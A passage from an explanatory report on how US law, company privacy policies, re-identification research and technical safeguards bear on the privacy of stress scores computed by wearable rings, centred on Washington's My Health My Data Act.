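Washington's My Health My Data Act very probably covers the ring maker's score too. The Act defines "collect" to include inferring and deriving data, and it covers health data that an algorithm works out from information unrelated to health. The Washington State Board of Nursing's *My Health My Data FAQ* (2025) gives the example of a shop that assigned customers a "pregnancy prediction score" based on their purchases. Neither the Act nor this example requires the inference to be correct. The ring maker could argue that its score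 measures bodily activation and reveals nothing about mental health, but the Act also covers data about bodily functions.

The maker may collect the woman's data only if she consents to collection for a specified purpose, or to the extent necessary to provide something she asked for. She bought the ring partly for its stress score, so the maker can compute the score without further permission. It would probably need her consent to train a new product on her recordings. It also needs separate consent to share her data with another company, unless she requested a service that depends on sharing, as she did when she connected the meditation app. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

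The app's developer then has the same duties if it does business in Washington or aims its product at people there. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) notes that the law may also protect people who live elsewhere, because it covers anyone whose health data a company processes in Washington. The Act does not cover employment data. According to IRMI's *Washington My Health My Data Act Definitions*, the state's attorney general can enforce the Act and individuals can sue. This gives it more force than a privacy law that only a regulator can enforce.

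### Advertisers and the Federal Trade Commission

In Washington, the maker can sell the score only with the consumer's signed authorisation, which must name the buyer and the purpose and expires after a year. The maker cannot refuse to serve someone who won't sign. The Act treats any exchange of data for something of value as a sale, so the same rules would apply if the maker traded data for free advertising services.

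The most relevant federal rule is the *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. It requires many health apps outside HIPAA to report breaches, including a company's own unauthorised disclosures. *FTC Finalizes Changes to Health Breach Notification Rule* explains that the rule covers internet-connected devices that track vital signs, fitness, sleep or mental health. An advertising identifier from a user's phone also counts as identifiable health information if the device's maker combines it with the user's health data and someone could use it to identify the user, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Final Rule to Expand Scope*.

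If the maker sent a consumer's score to an advertising platform without her permission, it would have to tell her and the FTC, but the platform would already have the score by then. This requirement also does not cover sharing she has authorised, even if she did not understand what she was agreeing to.

In its *Statement of the Commission on Breaches by Health Apps* (2021), the FTC admitted that it had never enforced the Health Breach Notification Rule, which was then more than ten years old. It later brought cases against GoodRx, a prescription discount service (Venable, *FTC Announces Final Changes to Health Breach Notification Rule*, 2024), and Easy Healthcare, the company behind an ovulation app, with a proposed settlement in the latter case in May 2023 (McDermott Will & Emery, *FTC Amends Health Breach Notification Rule*).

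In July 2026 the FTC, with authorities from California and Utah, sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers. Gardner Law's *FTC Targets Health Data Sharing and Privacy Claims* says the complaint accuses the company of sharing sensitive health information with advertising platforms after promising patients to keep it private. The company calls the claims "baseless", as Hughes (2026) reports in *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*, and the allegations remain unproven. None of these three companies is known for wearables, so the cases are weak evidence of how the FTC would treat a stress score.

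Health apps must still notify customers after a breach, even though the FTC withdrew its 2021 statement in September 2026. The headline of Derek Johnson's *FTC rescinds policy requiring health apps to notify customers after a breach* (2026) could suggest otherwise. The FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement* (2026) says that the statement "has been superseded by rulemaking" and cites the 2024 rule, which it leaves in force. The withdrawal may still mean that the FTC is less interested in enforcement, although it sued Hims & Hers only six weeks earlier.

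Congress is considering broader protection. In August 2026 a Senate committee approved the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, which would set HIPAA-like rules for data from wearables and health apps, as Liam Johnson (2026) reports in *Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee*. The full Senate still had to vote. The committee removed a duty to tell users that HIPAA does not protect their data, according to *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, a blog post by Sahha, which sells health data software. That duty would have been easy to meet and would have corrected the natural assumption that HIPAA applies. The House has also debated a general privacy standard, which opponents say would favour companies over consumers, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*. The article reports that nearly two dozen state privacy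 laws are already in place.

### Insurers, courts and the police

The Affordable Care Act bars health insurers from charging individuals more because of their health, but life and disability insurers are generally allowed to take health into account. A life insurer could see chronic stress as a risk and offer a discount in return for a year of readings. *Privacy in consumer wearable technologies* (Doherty, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) lists higher premiums among the possible harms of sharing wearable data, but it did not study what insurers do.

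Washington's Act gives the woman limited protection because it exempts personal information that companies handle under federal credit-reporting and financial privacy laws or the state's insurance privacy rules. The ring maker would need her authorisation to sell her score to an insurer, but once the insurer had it, those other rules could apply instead of the Act.

A court order is even harder to resist. Suppose the woman sues a driver who injured her and says she has been anxious ever since. The driver's lawyers could ask the court for her ring data, hoping it shows a run of low scores. HIPAA does not cover the ring's maker, and Washington's Act gives the maker no right to refuse a valid order. The Act also lets companies disclose health data to help investigate or prosecute crimes, though a company must show that the exemption applies.

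In a criminal case, the Fourth Amendment limits government searches, but courts have often given weaker protection to records that people hand over to a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for long-term phone location records. It is unclear whether the same reasoning extends to months of pulse recordings. The police may not need a court order if they can buy the data. Doherty and colleagues cite evidence that law enforcement agencies have bought commercial data, some of it from wearables, to track people's locations.

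### Is a stress score neural data in California?

If the woman lived in California, she might look to SB 1223, a 2024 law that adds "neural data" to the sensitive information in the state's consumer privacy act. An analysis for the California Assembly defines neural data as information that comes from measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system and is "not inferred from nonneural information". The peripheral nervous system consists of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, including those that run to the heart and sweat glands.

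The case for treating a reading as neural data is strongest for skin conductance, because only sympathetic nerves drive the sweat glands. But the electrodes measure how well skin carries a current, so a company could say that it infers nerve activity from sweat, which is not neural. The case is weaker still for a ring that uses light to detect the water in sweat. The law's wording supports either interpretation, and a court might have to decide.

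Heart rate probably doesn't count as neural data, because an optical sensor measures blood moving through the finger and a heart can beat without nerve signals. Heart rate variability is harder to classify because it reflects nerve activity more directly, but software still has to infer that activity from the timing of pulses.

A stress score computed from the pulse is then an inference from non-neural information, which the law excludes. If skin conductance did count as neural, the exclusion would not apply to a score based on it, though the score would still be calculated rather than measured. For a ring that combines both signals, whether the law covers the score might depend on how much each signal contributes.

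Makers weaken their defence when they advertise insight into the wearer's nervous system, because they will then find it awkward to argue in court that their devices measure only blood. Firstbeat, for example, defines stress by reference to the nervous system. The bill's history, however, supports the companies. An earlier version, described in an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, covered nervous system measurements that "neurotechnology" could process, and its definition did not exclude inferences. Lawmakers added that exclusion later, which suggests that they wanted to keep ordinary fitness trackers out of the law's scope.

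California's privacy act treats information about a consumer's health as sensitive, and a stress score may well qualify. Consumers can tell a business to limit how it uses sensitive data, but they have to make the request themselves. A follow-up bill, SB 44, proposed stricter limits for neural data, including deletion once a company has finished with it, according to a California Senate summary. Baker McKenzie's *Minding Your Data* (2024) notes that Colorado passed a neural data law shortly before California, and Law360's *What To Know As State 'Neural Data' Privacy Laws Emerge* describes further state laws.

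### What makers promise in their policies

Where the law offers little protection, a maker's privacy policy matters more. Doherty and colleagues rated the policies of 17 wearable makers on 24 criteria, such as whether users can delete their data. Two reviewers scored each criterion from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk), so totals could range from 24 to 72. Google did best with 33 and Xiaomi worst with 60. Among ring makers, Oura had only two high-risk ratings, while Ultrahuman was in the group with the weakest policies.

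The most common failing was in transparency reporting, on which 13 of the 17 makers were rated high risk. Transparency reporting means publishing how often governments and others request user data, including through court orders, and on what legal basis. Eight makers were rated high risk on whether they tell users about such requests. In July 2026 the digital rights group EFF reached a similar conclusion in Klosowski (2026), *Most Smart Watches, Rings, and Bands Lack Basic Transparency Reports*. The woman therefore might not learn that anyone had asked for her score.

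The average policy was 6,113 words long and would take about 26 minutes to read. In a survey of 106 users cited in *What Clinicians Should Tell Patients About Wearable Devices and Data Privacy*, 53 per cent did not know how their device handled their personal information.

Doherty and colleagues also stress that a good policy does not guarantee good practice. Google, which they scored highest, paid 391.5 million US dollars in 2022 to settle claims by 40 states that it had tracked people's location after they switched a tracking setting off. Device makers also cannot control what happens at connected services. In 2021, a breach at a platform for syncing fitness data exposed 61 million records of Fitbit and Apple users, although neither company had caused it.

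### Finding a person in anonymous data

Companies often say that they share only de-identified data, meaning data without names or other direct identifiers. Washington's Act does not cover such data if nobody can reasonably link it to a person and the company promises not to try to do so. The protection therefore depends on how readily someone can be identified from their pulse or the way they walk.

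In *Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense of security?*, Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues (2023) reviewed 72 studies. Researchers typically trained a model on recordings from known people, then used it to identify which of them a new recording came from. In 53 of the 57 studies that reported a rate of correct identification, the rate was between 86 and 100 per cent. The table shows some of the shortest recordings.

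| Recording | People | Length | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiogram from clothing, in daily life | 33 | 10 heartbeats | 96% |
| Wristband movement while walking | 30 | 10 seconds | 100% |
| Watch movement while brushing teeth | 51 | 50 seconds | 96% |
| Movement while typing | 34 | 30 seconds | 99% |
| Brain activity at rest, one electrode | 46 | 2 seconds | 95% |

Heart patterns can also stay recognisable for months. One system identified five firefighters from single heartbeats almost without error, even on heartbeats recorded six months after its training data. Only four of the 72 studies used the optical pulse signal that most watches and rings record, so there is less evidence for those devices.

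The groups were small, which makes the results look better. If there were a 0.1 per cent chance that the model couldn't tell any two people apart, the woman would have a 97 per cent chance of being distinguishable from everyone else in a group of 33. Among 100,000 other users, about 100 would look the same as her to the model, so her recording would narrow the search a great deal without identifying her. Chikwetu and colleagues found similar success in the four studies with more than 200 people, but the largest of these had 421, far fewer than the number of customers a ring maker has.

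Matching two recordings reveals a person's name only if one of the datasets includes names. An insurer or a wellness programme might have a dataset with both names and similar recordings. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI* uses the term "pseudo-reidentification" for most studies' results, which match recordings without naming anyone.

Ordinary personal details can make it much easier to re-identify people from their readings. In *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, Na, Yang and colleagues (2018) tried to match people's activity on Thursday and Friday with their activity from Monday to Wednesday. In one group of 4,720 adults, their best model matched 94.9 per cent using activity and six personal details, including age, sex, income and country of birth. The six details alone matched 81 per cent. Activity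 alone matched 6 per cent, or about 280 people, compared with about one by guessing.

Making the sensor data less detailed therefore gave little protection against re-identification. When Na and colleagues replaced the 20-minute activity totals with daily totals, the combined match rate fell only to 87 per cent. They recommend pooling many people's data before sharing it. Removing age, income and birthplace would also have helped more than using daily totals.

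### When the reading or the match is wrong

A correct inference can harm someone by revealing what she wanted to keep private, and a wrong one can do as much damage because whoever acts on it can't tell that it's wrong. Suppose a father in a custody dispute wears a ring that records a high stress score every time his daughter visits. He may dread the visits and want to keep that private, but he may also be laughing with her, in which case the score would be taken as evidence of a dread he never felt. The second case is a serious possibility because such scores follow felt stress only loosely.

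The father would also struggle to prove the score wrong, because his feelings left no record and he could offer only his own account of them. An insurer's customer may be worse off, since she may never learn that a score raised her premium. Washington's Act would let her see and delete her data but not correct it. California's privacy act does include a right to correct data, though a company could answer that the score accurately records what its formula produced.

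Re-identification can also link readings to the wrong person. The best model of Na and colleagues mismatched 242 of the 4,720 adults. An insurer relying on matches of that accuracy would judge about one person in 20 by somebody else's readings.

### What each safeguard leaves open

The simplest technical safeguard is to keep the recordings on the device, as the University of Southern California ring can. A maker that never receives the recordings cannot sell them, lose them in a breach or hand them to a court. But this protects the wearer less if the ring still uploads the score, which is what an insurer would want. A court can also order the wearer to produce data from her own phone.

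End-to-end encryption allows a backup that the maker cannot read. It fails as soon as she connects an app that needs the readable score.

Processing recordings only on the device makes it harder for makers to get the data they need to improve their models. Federated learning is one solution. The maker sends the same model to many devices, each device trains it on its own recordings, and only the changes go back to the maker's server. For example, if one setting in the model starts at 0.50 and three rings adjust it to 0.56, 0.47 and 0.53, the server averages these to 0.52 and sends out the new model without ever receiving a pulse recording.

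However, the server still received the information that one ring had raised the setting by 0.06, and in a model with millions of settings, such changes can reveal information about the data that produced them. Makers can encrypt the changes so that the server can read only their sum. *Wearable Devices in Cardiovascular Care*, a review, calls federated learning and end-to-end encryption "mature remedies". But federated learning protects data only during training and does not limit what the finished model infers about the woman or who receives the result.

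Differential privacy protects people whose data goes into published statistics. A computer adds random noise so that no one person's data makes much difference to the result. For any two databases that differ in one person's data, and any possible result:

probability of the result with database 1 ≤ e^ε × probability of the result with database 2

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε is 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65. Someone who thought the woman's score was equally likely to be 20 or 80 could be at most 62 per cent sure of either after seeing the result.

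Suppose the maker publishes the average stress score of 1,000 users in Seattle. Changing one person's score from 0 to 100 would move the average by 0.1 points. With ε set to 0.5, the standard method adds noise averaging 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2 points, which barely affects the statistic. In a team of five, one person can move the average by 20 points, so the noise would have to average 40 points, making the figure useless. Repeated publication weakens the guarantee because the values of ε add up. After ten weekly averages the total could reach 5, raising the guarantee's limit on the probability ratio to e⁵, or about 148.

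Differential privacy is a good way to share facts about a city, but it doesn't help protect the woman's own score, which is useful only if it is specific to her. It also leaves the original data in the maker's hands.

Deleting a reading limits how long it can harm the consumer. Under Washington's Act, the maker has 45 days to act on a deletion request, with one possible extension, and up to six months to clear its backups. It must also forward the request to everyone it shared the data with, and they must delete their copies. In other states, the consumer may depend on the maker's policy, and Doherty and colleagues rated four of the 17 makers high risk on deletion. Deletion cannot undo an insurer's past decision or remove a score from a court file. The Act doesn't cover de-identified copies, and it has no rule for models already trained on a consumer's recordings.

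Purpose limits apply even before a user thinks of deleting her data. In Washington, a company that collected her score to suggest meditations cannot start using it for advertising unless it tells her and she agrees. It can keep asking, though, and she may eventually agree because she is tired of the requests. If another company buys the ring maker, her data can transfer with the business without the signed authorisation that an ordinary sale of the data would need, although the new owner must follow the same law. Purpose limits also depend on someone noticing violations, and the user cannot see what happens on the maker's servers.
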